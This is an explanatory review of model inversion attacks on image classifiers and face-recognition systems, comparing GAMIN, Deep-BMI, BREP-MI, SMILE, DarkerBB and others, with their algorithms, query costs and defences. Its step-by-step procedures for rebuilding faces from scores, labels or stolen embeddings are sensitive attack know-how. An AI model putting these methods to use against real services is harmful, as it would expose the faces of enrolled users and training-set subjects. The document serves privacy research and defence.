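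This version of the attack mainly threatens the people who use a classifier, rather than the people whose photographs were used to train it. Wen and colleagues include it among their ten attacks on training data, but its lead author has since described it differently. The 2020 paper presents it as a way to recover a specific input, and *Purifier* groups it with attacks that use a single sample's scores to reveal information about that sample.

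Recovering inputs can be serious even when they were not training data. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) considers a thief who steals the database of a face-login system. The database holds an embedding for each user, which is a list of numbers computed from their face, but no photographs. The thief can query the system with public faces to learn how embeddings relate to images, then try to rebuild a user's face well enough to log in. The method is the same whether or not the model was trained on that user.

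### How much of each face comes from the target

There is a stronger case that the one-hot attack reveals training data, since it needs no leaked vector and its subject is a person in the training set. But the inverse network learned to generate faces from photographs of other people. Dionysiou and colleagues argue that each of its class faces is essentially an average of the auxiliary photographs that the target assigns to that class. If the target spread the CelebA pictures evenly over its 530 names, the face for each name would be a blend of about 370 pictures of strangers. The target determines which pictures go into the blend and how much weight each one gets. The blend may resemble the person if, for example, most of the strangers share that person's beard and face shape, but it cannot include a scar that none of them has.

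Dionysiou and colleagues also made such a blend directly. Using a classifier trained on the 40 people in the AT&T dataset, they found the CelebA photographs that it assigned to one of those people with at least 0.6 confidence, and averaged them. The result was poor and resembled the faces from the inverse network. Some of the network's faces for different people also looked much alike.

A separate classifier recognized the right person in 53% of the inverse network's class faces, whereas guessing among 40 people would be right 2.5% of the time. Some information about the individuals must therefore have come from the target. Yet for the eight published faces, the target's own confidence in the right person was between 0.0008 and 0.0182, compared with at least 0.90 for real photographs.

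The 53% may also be inflated. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) examined faces from newer attacks that did not look like the intended person. Separate classifiers still classified 74% to 98% of them as that person, compared with less than 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers. Those attacks search for images that raise the target model's confidence, which tends to produce patterns that fool other classifiers too. The inverse network does not search this way, so its score is probably less inflated.

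Yang and colleagues ran no control to separate the two contributions, such as using the same network to reconstruct faces from a target that had never trained on those people. Wen and colleagues came closer by giving the attacker auxiliary data from a different distribution. The reconstructions scored slightly better on FID than with data from the target's own distribution (330 versus 358). Wen and colleagues also matched each reconstruction to the most similar training image. With 1,000 training images, every image was the best match for at least one reconstruction, but with 20,000 only about 8% were, because the attack was returning variations on a small number of typical faces.

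In their most direct test, they added a black square, 16 pixels wide, to the bottom right corner of some of the target's training images, where it could not be mistaken for part of a face. They gave the attacker both marked and unmarked auxiliary images, but the square never appeared in the inverse network's reconstructions. Two white-box attacks, DeepInversion and Revealer, clearly recovered it from a model trained on marked faces.

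## GAMIN: attacking a convolutional network without data or knowledge of its design

The inverse network works only if the attacker can find many pictures that resemble the private ones. GAMIN (Generative Adversarial Model Inversion), which Aïvodji and colleagues published in September 2019, uses no outside pictures. It starts from random noise and learns about the training data only from the target's answers to queries. Of the early attacks on image classifiers, it comes closest to needing only query access to a finished model and almost no knowledge of it.

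### Knowing only the shape of inputs and outputs

In the setting Aïvodji and colleagues call "agnostic", the attacker doesn't know the target model's architecture or weights, has none of its training data and doesn't know what kind of data the developer used. The attacker knows only the dimensions of the inputs and outputs, for example that the model accepts a 28-by-28 grid of numbers and returns ten scores.

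Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, call inversion without prior knowledge "a limiting case", because early studies usually gave the attacker some information, such as public data or known attributes. GAMIN comes close to that case, but its networks use convolutional layers, which suit images, so the attacker has to know or guess that the input is an image. The attack also compares the target's whole confidence vector with an imitation of it, so it needs a service that returns confidence scores.

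### Two networks that learn together

GAMIN trains two networks at once. The generator turns ten random numbers into an image, and the surrogate learns to imitate the target's scores. The 2016 attack on softmax regression finished copying the model before inverting it. Because GAMIN trains the generator and surrogate together, many of its queries use images like those the generator is currently producing, which is where the surrogate most needs to be accurate.

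An ordinary GAN trains its generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. GAMIN has no real images, so the surrogate takes the discriminator's place. Each round has six steps:

1. Feed random numbers into the generator to make 64 images.
2. Make another 64 images of pure noise.
3. Send all 128 to the target and record its scores.
4. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce its loss.
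5. Update a balancing factor, k.
6. Freeze the surrogate, feed the generator fresh random numbers, and adjust the generator's weights so that the surrogate assigns its images to the chosen class.

The attacker needs the surrogate for the last step because they can't compute gradients through the target. They have full access to the surrogate, so they can compute its gradients exactly.

The surrogate's loss is

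L_S = L(noise) − k × L(generated)

where L is the cross-entropy between the target's scores y and the surrogate's scores ŷ, −Σ yᵢ ln ŷᵢ, averaged over the images. For given target scores, it is lowest when the two networks agree. After each round, k changes:

k_new = k + λ × (γ × L(noise) − L(generated))

Here γ is the attacker's target ratio between the two losses, and λ sets how fast k changes. Aïvodji and colleagues used γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, and started k at 0.001.

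GAMIN adapts this scheme from *BEGAN* (Berthelot, Schumm and Metz, 2017), which introduced it for ordinary GANs. A discriminator often becomes too good too early, and if it scores every generated image badly, the scores don't show how to improve the generator. The BEGAN discriminator is trained to compress and rebuild real images well and generated images badly. The second task is the reason for the minus sign, and k controls how much weight that task gets.

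GAMIN uses noise where BEGAN uses real photographs. The surrogate should match the target's outputs on every image, but because of the minus sign, a positive k trains it to differ from the target on generated images. BEGAN keeps k between 0 and 1. GAMIN's published algorithm sets no such limits, so k can become negative, and it falls whenever the loss on generated images is more than half the loss on noise. Once k is negative, the two minus signs cancel and the surrogate learns to match the target on both noise and generated images, which the attack probably depends on.

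### One round in numbers

In a made-up example, the target model recognizes only three digits, 1, 3 and 8, and an attacker wants to see what its 3 looks like. The round uses one noise image and one generated image to keep the arithmetic short.

| Image | Target's scores for 1, 3, 8 | Surrogate's scores for 1, 3, 8 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Generated | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.18 |

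The surrogate's loss is 1.00 − 0.001 × 1.18, or almost 1.00, so in this round it learns almost entirely from the noise image. The balancing factor k becomes 0.001 + 0.01 × (0.5 × 1.00 − 1.18), or about −0.006, so it is negative after a single round. If the gap stayed this large, k would reach about −1 after 150 rounds, and generated images would count as much as noise.

The attacker then updates the generator. Suppose the surrogate gives the generator's next image a score of 0.32 for the digit 3. The generator's loss is −ln 0.32, or 1.14. The attacker calculates how each of the generator's weights affects the loss and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, after which the score might be 0.35 and the loss 1.05. The target's score of 0.6 for the earlier image affects the generator only through what the surrogate learned from it.

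### Choosing a generator and cleaning up its images

Networks that train against each other can get worse as well as better, and the attacker has no private images to check the results against. GAMIN therefore borrows a convergence score from BEGAN:

M = L(noise) + |γ × L(noise) − L(generated)|

A low score means the surrogate imitates the target well on noise and the two losses are close to the intended ratio. The example round scores 1.68, while the finished attacks on digit classifiers averaged between 0.06 and 0.19. The attacker sets a limit on the number of queries, saves both networks whenever M improves, and then uses the generator with the lowest score.

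Single images from that generator are noisy. Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that when a class contains varied pictures, the generated images don't converge to any one of them, but their average moves towards the class average. They therefore combine 1,000 generated images, using steps that also require no private data. They break each image into frequencies with a Fourier transform and keep only the frequencies that occur in at least 90% of the images, which removes most of the fine detail. They then convert the images back, blur them, apply an edge-detection filter and take the median value of each pixel.

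### Five digit classifiers

The main test used five classifiers that Aïvodji and colleagues trained on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They attacked all five with the same generator and surrogate designs, then showed the resulting images to 13 volunteers, who named the digit or said they could not decide. In the table, fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's scores match the target's on random noise, where 1 is a perfect match.

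| Target | Design | Test accuracy | Fidelity | Convergence score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Softmax regression, no hidden layers | 83% | 0.91 | 0.06 | 55.3% |
| MLP1 | One hidden layer of 100 units | 91% | 0.73 | 0.08 | 49.2% |
| MLP2 | Two hidden layers of 200 units | 94% | 0.71 | 0.18 | 28.4% |
| CNN1 | One convolutional layer | 99% | 0.83 | 0.19 | 26.9% |
| CNN2 | Two convolutional layers | 99% | 0.56 | 0.16 | 20.7% |

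The paper's abstract reports recognizable digits for "up to 60%" of labels. That figure comes from softmax regression, where most volunteers recognized six of the ten digits. Softmax regression is the simplest model and the one from which the 2015 attack got its best faces. Against CNN2, most volunteers recognized only one of the ten digits.

On most digits, the attack on CNN2 did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Volunteers gave 27 correct answers out of 130 (20.7%), but between 7 and 13 of those came from the one digit that most of them recognized. Their accuracy on the other nine digits averaged 12% to 17%.

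Aïvodji and colleagues attribute the decline to how each model classifies images. Softmax regression links each class directly to pixels, while a CNN first turns the image into patterns, so its decision boundaries are less closely tied to the image. Results also varied by digit. Volunteers usually recognized 2s and 3s but rarely 1s, perhaps because a 1 has few distinctive features. With MLP1, all 13 volunteers recognized the 3 and only one recognized the 9.

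An attacker could not have told these successes from the failures. The attacks on MLP1's 1 and 9 had better convergence scores (0.07 and 0.08) than the attack on its 5 (0.11), but only 15% and 8% of volunteers recognized the 1 and the 9, compared with 69% for the 5. Fidelity is no more reliable, since it was higher for CNN1 than for MLP1 even though volunteers recognized far fewer of CNN1's digits. GAMIN measures fidelity on noise, so a high value is weak evidence of how well the surrogate would treat a real digit.

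With CNN2, the surrogate assigned every generated image to the chosen class, but people mostly recognized nothing in the images. Pixel search fails on CNNs in the same way, and GAMIN has little to prevent it, since neither of its networks has received a natural image. A poor choice of surrogate doesn't obviously explain the failure. Aïvodji and colleagues deliberately made the surrogate different from the targets, but its two convolutional layers have 32 and 64 filters, the same numbers as CNN2's.

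The survey was also an easier test than the agnostic setting, because the volunteers knew that they were looking at digits and had ten to choose from. An attacker who knows only the dimensions of the input would first have to recognize that the blurred shape is a digit.

### Queries and time

Each attack reconstructed one class and used up to 1,280,000 queries. The best generator appeared after 320,000 queries on average. Making that many queries takes about six hours at 70 milliseconds each, the delay that Fredrikson and colleagues had assumed. Training the two networks adds little time if the attacker has a graphics processor.

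These averages are uncertain. A round uses 128 queries, so the budget lasts 10,000 rounds, but the paper reports that the best generator appeared after 2,000 to 20,000 "batches". That range fits the budget only if a batch is 64 queries, which would make the average 160,000 queries rather than 320,000. Either way, the attacker can't know in advance when the best generator will appear, and anyone who follows the published procedure uses the whole budget, which takes about 25 hours for one digit.

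Aïvodji and colleagues compare GAMIN's six hours with the 50 to 80 days that the 2015 black-box attack needed against a perceptron. However, that attack reconstructed faces of 10,304 pixels, whereas an MNIST digit has 784. If the 50-day figure is scaled to 784 pixels with the same number of steps, the 2015 attack would take about four days. GAMIN would then be about 15 times faster, rather than 200.

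GAMIN has to start again for each class, which is a serious problem when a classifier has many. At 320,000 queries per class, attacking all 530 people in the FaceScrub classifier would take about 170 million queries, while the inverse network covered all of them with 195,727. Aïvodji and colleagues suggested that a future version could invert several classes at once.

### Portraits sorted by skin type

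The second test was closer to a real privacy problem. The Pilot Parliaments dataset, compiled by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, contains 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from several countries, labelled by sex and by six categories of skin colour. Aïvodji and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,079 of the portraits to predict the skin category. On the remaining portraits, CNN1 was right 99% of the time. Softmax regression was right only 33% of the time, against 17% for guessing, but the researchers kept it for comparison.

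The attack on CNN1 produced blurry images with faint outlines of a face. The attack on the softmax model produced clearer outlines of heads and clothes, but unlike the digits, these images did not approach the average of their class. Neither set showed any sign of skin colour, even in the middle of the face, although the models had been trained to classify it. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that the surrogate had picked up contours instead. The classifiers may themselves have used contours or backdrops, since portraits from one parliament often share a style, or the attack may have missed the features they used.

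No volunteers judged the portraits, and the clearer ones came from a model that barely worked. Aïvodji and colleagues argue that revealing the clothes alone might be a privacy breach. They compare the result to property inference, an attack that reveals a general fact about a training set, such as the dialect of the speakers in a collection of recordings. Here, an attacker who knew nothing about the model might learn that the training pictures are formal portraits, which is a real leak even though it doesn't reveal anyone's face.

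### Differential privacy and rounded scores

Aïvodji and colleagues also attacked a version of MLP1 that they had trained with differential privacy (ε = 2.9). Differential privacy lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 89% but did not stop the attack. The surrogate was about as faithful as it was without differential privacy (0.74 against 0.73), and volunteers could still recognize digits, although the convergence score worsened from 0.08 to 0.16.

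This is expected because the guarantee covers only single examples, and removing one 3 from about 6,000 barely changes the average 3. To hide what a whole class has in common, the guarantee would have to cover the class as a group. In the simplest form of the guarantee, the ε for a group of n examples is n times the ε for one. With the same training, a person with seven photographs in the training set would therefore have an ε of about 20, which is very weak protection. Strong protection would require much more noise and reduce accuracy much more.

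The researchers did not test rounding the model's scores, the defence that had worked against the 2015 attack on softmax regression. They expected rounding to make the surrogate less accurate and perhaps cause the attack to fail. But they also thought it could backfire, because coarser scores might make the boundaries between classes easier for the generator to learn from.

### When a class average exposes someone

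Even a perfect GAMIN attack would usually return a class average, which exposes an individual only if the class represents one person. Aïvodji and colleagues raise this objection and add that the average reveals more when the person's photographs are alike, for example when all are taken from the same angle.

The average must also differ from what anyone could find elsewhere. An attacker could produce an average handwritten 3 from public samples without querying the target, and it would expose none of the people whose handwriting is in MNIST. The skin categories also pool many people, so neither of GAMIN's tests could have exposed an individual, however well the attack worked. Aïvodji and colleagues never tried it on a face recognizer with one class per person.

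A class image can come quite close to the training photographs. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) ran the 2015 attack on a classifier of AT&T faces at several points in its training. The longer the model had trained, the more the reconstruction resembled the person's training photographs. The same paper cites evidence that inversion works better on overfitted models, which do much better on their training data than on new data. Aïvodji and colleagues avoided such models because they wanted realistic targets, so a badly overfitted face recognizer would be an easier target than any they tried. GAMIN would probably still have failed against one, because it struggled with 28-by-28 digits when the target was a CNN, and a recognizable face needs far more detail.

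### Which attack on CNNs came first

Aïvodji and colleagues incorrectly claimed that convolutional models "were not targeted by model inversion attacks in previous works". Yang and colleagues had described their black-box attack on CNNs seven months earlier, which the GAMIN paper does not mention in its citations. It does cite *Deep Models Under the GAN*, which had reported that the 2015 attack failed on a CNN.

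In 2023, by contrast, Dionysiou and colleagues credited Yang and colleagues with the only earlier black-box attack to succeed on image classifiers, and called the images from both GAMIN and the 2015 attack "semantically meaningless". They took that phrase from Yang and colleagues' paper, which predates GAMIN and applies it only to the 2015 attack. They also gave their own reason, that GAMIN's portraits show blurry contours without anyone's recognizable features.

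That is fair for the portraits and close to fair for CNN2, but not for the simpler digit models, where volunteers were right about half the time. Dionysiou and colleagues put GAMIN's average success on digits at 25%, compared with 95.45% for their own attack, Deep-BMI. The 25% matches the average for MLP2 and the two CNNs, but the average for all five targets is 36%. Deep-BMI also used an image generator trained on handwritten letters, which an agnostic attacker would not have.

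| | Inverse network | GAMIN |
|---|---|---|
| First published | February 2019 | September 2019 |
| Outside pictures needed | Many, of the same general kind | None |
| Best evidence on CNNs | Clear faces from a 530-person classifier, in its authors' judgement | One digit in ten recognized by most volunteers on CNN2 |
| Queries | 195,727 for all 530 people | About 320,000 for one class |
| Test with human volunteers | No | Yes, 13 people |

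Yang and colleagues therefore have the better claim to the first black-box attack that worked on CNNs. GAMIN has a narrower claim, having recovered a little information from CNNs without outside images or knowledge of their design. Its convincing results came from models without convolutional layers.

Later researchers mostly gave the attacker more help. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares ten black-box attacks on image classifiers, all of which use a GAN or another type of image generator. One of them, LOKT, trains a generator and surrogates on the target's outputs, much as GAMIN does, but it also uses public images. GINVER, a black-box attack in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, needs no auxiliary data, but it attacks a network split between a device and a server and recovers the user's input rather than the training data.

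## Attacks that need fewer queries or only the predicted label

GAMIN used no outside pictures but needed about 320,000 queries to reconstruct one blurry digit, while the inverse network needed a query for every public photograph. Deep-BMI, which Dionysiou and colleagues published in 2023, trains an image generator offline on public photographs, then queries the target only with images that the generator produces.

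### Searching 20 numbers instead of 10,304 pixels

The generator is a variational autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder compresses each public picture into a code of 20 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. Training also makes the codes follow a normal distribution, so the attacker can feed the decoder 20 random numbers and get a new picture of the same general kind.

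To reconstruct a person, the attacker looks for the code z that maximizes

f_label(G(z))

where G is the decoder and f_label is the target's confidence in that person. One of the search methods, adaptive hill climbing, starts from a single code and changes its numbers one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the confidence and adjusts the size of its steps as it goes.

Testing each of the decoder's 20 input numbers in both directions takes 40 queries, compared with 20,608 for the pixels of an AT&T photograph. Searching the decoder's inputs also avoids most of the meaningless images that pixel search finds, because a decoder trained on faces produces mostly faces.

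The protection depends on which public pictures the generator was trained on. With a generator trained on clothing, Deep-BMI did no better on digits than the inverse network had. Its images were meaningless, but the target model still gave them a confidence of 0.9999 for all ten digits.

### What volunteers recognized

Dionysiou and colleagues attacked two CNNs, one that classified MNIST digits and one that recognized the 40 people in the AT&T dataset. They used a generator trained on handwritten letters for the first and one trained on CelebA for the second. They tried six search methods and showed 22 volunteers three reconstructions from each. For faces, they copied the five-choice format of the 2015 study.

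On average, volunteers identified 95.45% of the digits and 60.05% of the faces. Random guessing would be right less than 20% of the time on faces. The results for faces varied widely by search method:

| Search method | Correct answers on faces | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes, keeping the best | 56% | 20,000 for one person | 5.6 minutes |
| Adaptive hill climbing | 71% | 230 for one person | 21 seconds |
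| MAP-Elites | 46% | 10,000 for all 40 people | 2.6 hours |
| CVT-MAP-Elites | 78% | 10,000 for all 40 people | 8.3 hours |

The last two methods target every person at once, keeping the best images found so far for each. CVT-MAP-Elites also keeps many different images per person. Volunteers saw five of them for each face, which probably helped its score. Each method was tested on only three faces, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

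In the first row, the attack only drew random faces and kept the one the target scored highest, yet volunteers still picked the right person more than half the time. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from having a good supply of faces to choose from.

A separate classifier recognized 61% of Deep-BMI's faces, compared with 53% for the inverse network. The inverse network's images were closer to the originals pixel by pixel, which is expected because they are blurry averages.

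### How many queries it saves

Dionysiou and colleagues report that Deep-BMI saves 234,306 queries compared with the attack by Yang and colleagues. They subtract Deep-BMI's 10,000 queries for all 40 people from the inflated count of 244,306 for the earlier attack. With CelebA alone, the saving would be 185,727 queries.

Even that comparison overstates Deep-BMI's advantage, because the inverse network covered 530 people. Per person, the inverse network used about 370 queries and Deep-BMI used 250. Hill climbing saves the most queries when an attacker wants a single face, because it needs only 230, while the inverse network needs all its queries before it can produce one. Hill climbing is also quicker for attacking everyone, since running it 40 times would take about 9,200 queries and 14 minutes.

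These times come from a four-core computer without a graphics processor. They exclude the time to train the generator, which the attacker can train in private and reuse.

Dionysiou and colleagues say that Deep-BMI needs only the top score. That suits the all-class methods, which can assign each image to the person with the highest score. A search for one person also needs that person's score when someone else's is higher, unless the attacker first finds an image that the target model identifies as that person.

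### Moving away from the boundary

Hill climbing needs a score, so it doesn't work when a service returns only a name. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, presented the first attack for this setting, BREP-MI. They reasoned that an image deep inside a person's class is a better likeness than one near its edge. An attacker can't see how deep an image is, but can check whether nearby images keep the same label.

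BREP-MI searches the codes of a GAN trained on public faces:

1. Generate random faces until the target gives one the right name. Call its code z.
2. Pick 32 random points on a sphere of radius R around z, turn each into a face and ask the target for its label.
3. If some points lose the label, move z away from them.
4. If all 32 keep the label, save z and multiply R by 1.3.
5. Repeat until no larger sphere fits.

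The direction of each move is

d = (1/N) × Σ Φ(z + R·uₙ) × uₙ

where N is the number of points, uₙ is the direction from z to point n, and Φ is 0 if the point keeps the label and −1 if it loses it. The new code is z + α × d, where α sets the step size. If the move takes z out of the class, the attacker cancels it and draws new points.

Suppose a code had only two numbers and the attacker tested four points, one each to the right of, to the left of, above and below z. If only the right-hand point lost the label, d would be (−0.25, 0), so z would move left. With the starting radius of 2, α is 2/3, so the step is about 0.17.

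Kahla and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, the average of d lines up with the true gradient as the sphere's radius grows. For deep networks, the match improves only up to a certain radius and then worsens.

### What labels alone gave away

Kahla and colleagues tested BREP-MI on face classifiers and used a separate classifier to judge the results. In the main test, the GAN was trained on images of other people from the same collection as the private faces. They then repeated the attack with a GAN trained on FFHQ, a varied collection of portraits from a different source.

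| Private faces | Inverse network | BREP-MI | BREP-MI with FFHQ | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 1,000 people | 1.7% | 75.7% | 46.0% | 82.0% |
| PubFig83, 50 people | 2.0% | 66.0% | 80.0% | 62.0% |
| FaceScrub, 200 people | 0.5% | 35.7% | 39.2% | 48.0% |

The inverse network did far worse, even though it had access to scores. Its 53% in the Deep-BMI comparison came from a classifier covering only 40 people. Kahla and colleagues attribute the difference to the GAN, which they consider a better way to use public photographs than training a network to map scores to images.

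The FFHQ column supports them. On CelebA, switching to less similar public faces lowered the attack's success rate by 30 percentage points. On the other two datasets, the switch raised it because their own public portions contained only 33 and 330 people, too few to train a good generator.

BREP-MI needs 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person, which appears to cover finding a good image but not deciding when to stop. The published procedure stops only after more than 1,000 rounds without a larger sphere, which adds about 32,000 queries. Stopping late can also lower the success rate. On CelebA, the rate rose to 80% among people whose spheres reached a radius of about 12.6, then fell to 60% for the few that reached 21. By then the search was apparently fitting quirks of the target model, and an attacker without real photographs can't tell when that starts.

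A later attack, LOKT, transfers what the target's labels reveal to surrogate models and attacks those instead of searching the target step by step. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) explains that LOKT trains a GAN with the help of the target's labels, which turns the problem into a white-box one. A survey, *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025), reports that LOKT improves on earlier label-only attacks by more than 15% on several benchmarks. LOKT still needs public face images to train the GAN.

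### Thousands of people and a small budget

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Head to Tail* that most of these tests were too easy. The target models recognized at most about 1,000 people from 64-by-64-pixel images, and the attacker's generator was often trained on the same image collection as the target. The researchers instead attacked publicly available models trained on images of 2,622 to 10,575 people, using generators trained on different collections.

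They first showed why copying such a model is hard. They sent 20,000 generated faces to a network that recognizes 8,631 people. The network assigned no faces to 65.9% of the names, and five or more to only 9%. This is a long-tailed distribution, in which a few classes get most of the examples. Doubling the number of faces barely helped, because most of the extra ones went to names that already had many.

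Their attack, SMILE, works with this imbalance:

1. Send 2,500 generated faces to the target and record the scores.
2. Take a face recognizer that someone else trained on other people, keep most of its layers fixed, and train three new classifiers on top to imitate the target. Give extra weight to names that rarely appear among the target's ten highest scores.
3. Run a white-box attack on this surrogate to get a rough face.
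4. Improve the face with 1,000 queries to the real target.

SMILE runs its first step only once for all targets, so it needs 3,500 queries for one person and 52,500 for 50 people. RLBMI, an earlier attack that searches by trial and error, needs 80,000 per person. Li and colleagues note that commercial face services charge $0.001 or more per query, so one face would cost about $3.50 with SMILE and $80 with RLBMI.

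A separate model recognized 39% to 44% of the faces SMILE reconstructed from the 8,631-person network when the generator had trained on CelebA, and 69% to 74% when it had trained on FFHQ. For RLBMI, the figures were 43% with CelebA and 63% with FFHQ, but some of its successes were badly distorted images that the separate model wrongly accepted, so its real results were probably worse. A white-box attack reached 98% to 100%. Each figure is based on only 49 people.

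*PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which changes to make. The program changes the code from which StyleGAN2, an image generator, produces an image, and earns a reward when the target model gives that image the right name. Shou reports success rates of 79.7% on CelebA (76.3% for RLBMI), 44.3% on PubFig83 (41.5%) and 48.5% on FaceScrub (43.1%).

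The claim that PPO-MI needs only 20,000 queries is doubtful. The paper also reports 40,000 training episodes, and each step of an episode queries the target model on two images. Its comparison lists RLBMI at 40,000 queries, half the number Li and colleagues report. The accuracy gains are also small enough to need confirmation.

### Faces behind embeddings and similarity scores

Many commercial face systems turn each photograph into an embedding and compare it with the embeddings of enrolled users, rather than choosing from a fixed list of names. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiffMI* that the private faces belong to those users, who need not appear in the training data. Attacks on these systems therefore recover the faces of enrolled users rather than training examples.

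The attacker usually starts with a stolen embedding. *LBFTI* (2026) assumes it comes from a leaked database or an intercepted transmission. As with the inverse network, the attacker then queries the system with other faces and trains a network on the results. *CLIP-FTI* (2025) reports that early networks of this kind produced blurry faces even with white-box access, and that most later attacks relied on StyleGAN for visual quality. *GMoE-FTI* (2026) trains one network on several types of face recognizer so that it can also invert embeddings from systems the attacker never queried.

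DiffMI skips this training. It uses a diffusion model already trained on CelebA-HQ, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. The attacker generates 1,000 faces, keeps the three whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one, and adjusts the noise that produced them. Against a system designed to resist inversion, the black-box version made 40% of people recognizable to a different face recognizer after 20,000 queries, and gains slowed after 100,000. The paper's figure of 1,300 queries is for the white-box version.

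DarkerBB, the attack in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), needs no stolen embedding, only a service that reports how similar a submitted photograph is to a particular user. It builds each face as an average face plus a weighted mix of 1,024 "eigenfaces", the main ways FFHQ portraits differ. At each step, it tries changing all the weights at once in a random direction and in the opposite one, compares the two similarity scores and moves in the direction that scored higher. This takes 20,000 steps of two queries each, or 40,000 queries, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 20,000.

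They tested the results by using face recognizers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, after replacing one photograph in each matching pair with a reconstruction. ArcFace, the recognizer DarkerBB had attacked, was right 99.78% of the time, almost the same as with real photographs. FaceNet, which the attack had never queried, was right 92.23% of the time, against 99.18% with real photographs. On a harder test with large age differences, FaceNet's accuracy was 82%, against 91.55% with real photographs. FaceNet gives the fairer measure because long searches keep raising the target recognizer's score after the likeness has stopped improving.

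How much an embedding reveals depends on what it is for. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) compared four kinds of attack and found that 67% to 100% of faces rebuilt from ArcFace and AdaFace embeddings were accepted as the right person. Embeddings from image encoders not designed for face recognition revealed much less.

### Fewer queries, stronger assumptions about the data

| Attack | What the target returns | Queries | What the attacker brings |
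|---|---|---|---|
| GAMIN | All scores | About 320,000 per class | No pictures |
| Deep-BMI | Scores | 230 for one person | Generator trained on CelebA |
| BREP-MI | Label | 10,000 to 16,000 per person | GAN trained on public faces |
| SMILE | Scores | 2,500, plus 1,000 per person | Ready-made face generator and face recognizer |
| PPO-MI | Scores | 20,000, by its own count | Ready-made StyleGAN2 |
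| DiffMI, black-box | Similarity to a stolen embedding | 20,000 for 40% success | Diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ |
| DarkerBB | Similarity score | About 40,000 per person | Eigenfaces from FFHQ |

The query counts aren't directly comparable, because some target models distinguish ten digits and others thousands of people. But every attack after GAMIN replaced queries or scores with prior knowledge of what faces look like. Such knowledge is easy to get for faces, since good generators are free to download, but much harder to get for private data with no public equivalent. Dionysiou and colleagues give the example of medical images, where an attacker may find only a few unrepresentative pictures.

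Prior knowledge also makes it harder to tell what came from the target. In the extreme case, *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) replaces public photographs with AI-generated ones, and its label-only version picks a generated example of the class. For "dog", it returns a picture of a dog, which reflects what the generator learned about dogs and reveals nothing about the target's training set. BREP-MI and SMILE do better, because separate models recognize particular people in their results. But Ho and colleagues found that a separate classifier can accept a face that doesn't look like the person.

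### What hiding scores and limiting queries still achieve

Returning only labels would stop Deep-BMI as published, and Dionysiou and colleagues suggest it as a countermeasure. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), recent high-resolution attacks use scores at every stage, to choose starting images, guide the search and make the final selection.

BREP-MI shows that hiding scores is not enough to protect a classifier trained on a few hundred people. Hiding them works better when there are thousands, because a label-only attack on someone can't start until the classifier labels a generated face as that person. Li and colleagues found that after 40,000 attempts, more than half of the 8,631 people still had no generated face labeled as theirs. The rest are more exposed. For the people whose names came up most often, SMILE's surrogate used only labels and 2,500 queries to produce faces that a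 separate model recognized 16% to 39% of the time. A company can't assume that the average risk applies to everyone in its training set.

Query limits work best against the attacks that have the least information. Under a cap of 1,000 queries a day, BREP-MI would need 10 to 16 days to reconstruct one person's face, but Deep-BMI could reconstruct four people's faces in a day. Attackers can spread queries over many accounts, though Li and colleagues point out that a long run of similar faces is easy to detect.

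Developers can also change the model. *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes having the model give the same answer for all inputs close to the one submitted, which would hide the small changes that both score-based and label-only attacks follow. An older defence trains the classifier to retain less information about its inputs. In Kahla and colleagues' test, it cut BREP-MI's success from 63% to 34%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 89% to 66%.

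Li and colleagues tested four defences that lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. Separate models recognized 6% to 31% of the faces SMILE reconstructed from the defended networks, compared with 39% to 90% of those from undefended networks of other designs trained on the same people. A white-box attack still scored above 80% in most of the same tests, so these defences help mainly while the weights stay secret.

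## Recovering one particular training image

To recover one particular photograph instead of a class average, an attacker has to separate its effect on the model from the effects of all the other training examples. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes simplify this task by assuming that the attacker knows how the developer trained the model and has every training example except one.

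A real attacker would rarely know so much. Balle and colleagues chose this assumption because a defence that stops such an attacker also stops anyone who knows less.

### Finding the last example by subtraction

Anyone who knows nine of ten salaries and the average of all ten can work out the tenth. Something similar works for simple models such as linear and logistic regression. Training one of these to its optimum means adjusting the weights until the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. The attacker can compute the gradients of the examples they know, and the missing example's gradient must cancel the rest:

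∇c(z, θ) = −Σ ∇c(z′, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, c is the loss, z is the missing example and the sum covers every known example z′. Balle and colleagues proved that if the model includes a constant term, the attacker can solve this equation exactly for both the example and its label. The attack needs no auxiliary data, and it works whether or not the model overfits.

Neural networks have no such formula, so the attacker has to learn from examples how a change in the last training image changes the model:

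1. Add one auxiliary image to the known examples and train a model the way the developer did.
2. Repeat this with thousands of other auxiliary images. Each of these "shadow models" differs from the others only in its last training image.
3. Train a reconstructor network on the results, with a shadow model's weights as the input and its last image as the right answer.
4. Give the reconstructor the target model's weights. Its output is the reconstruction.

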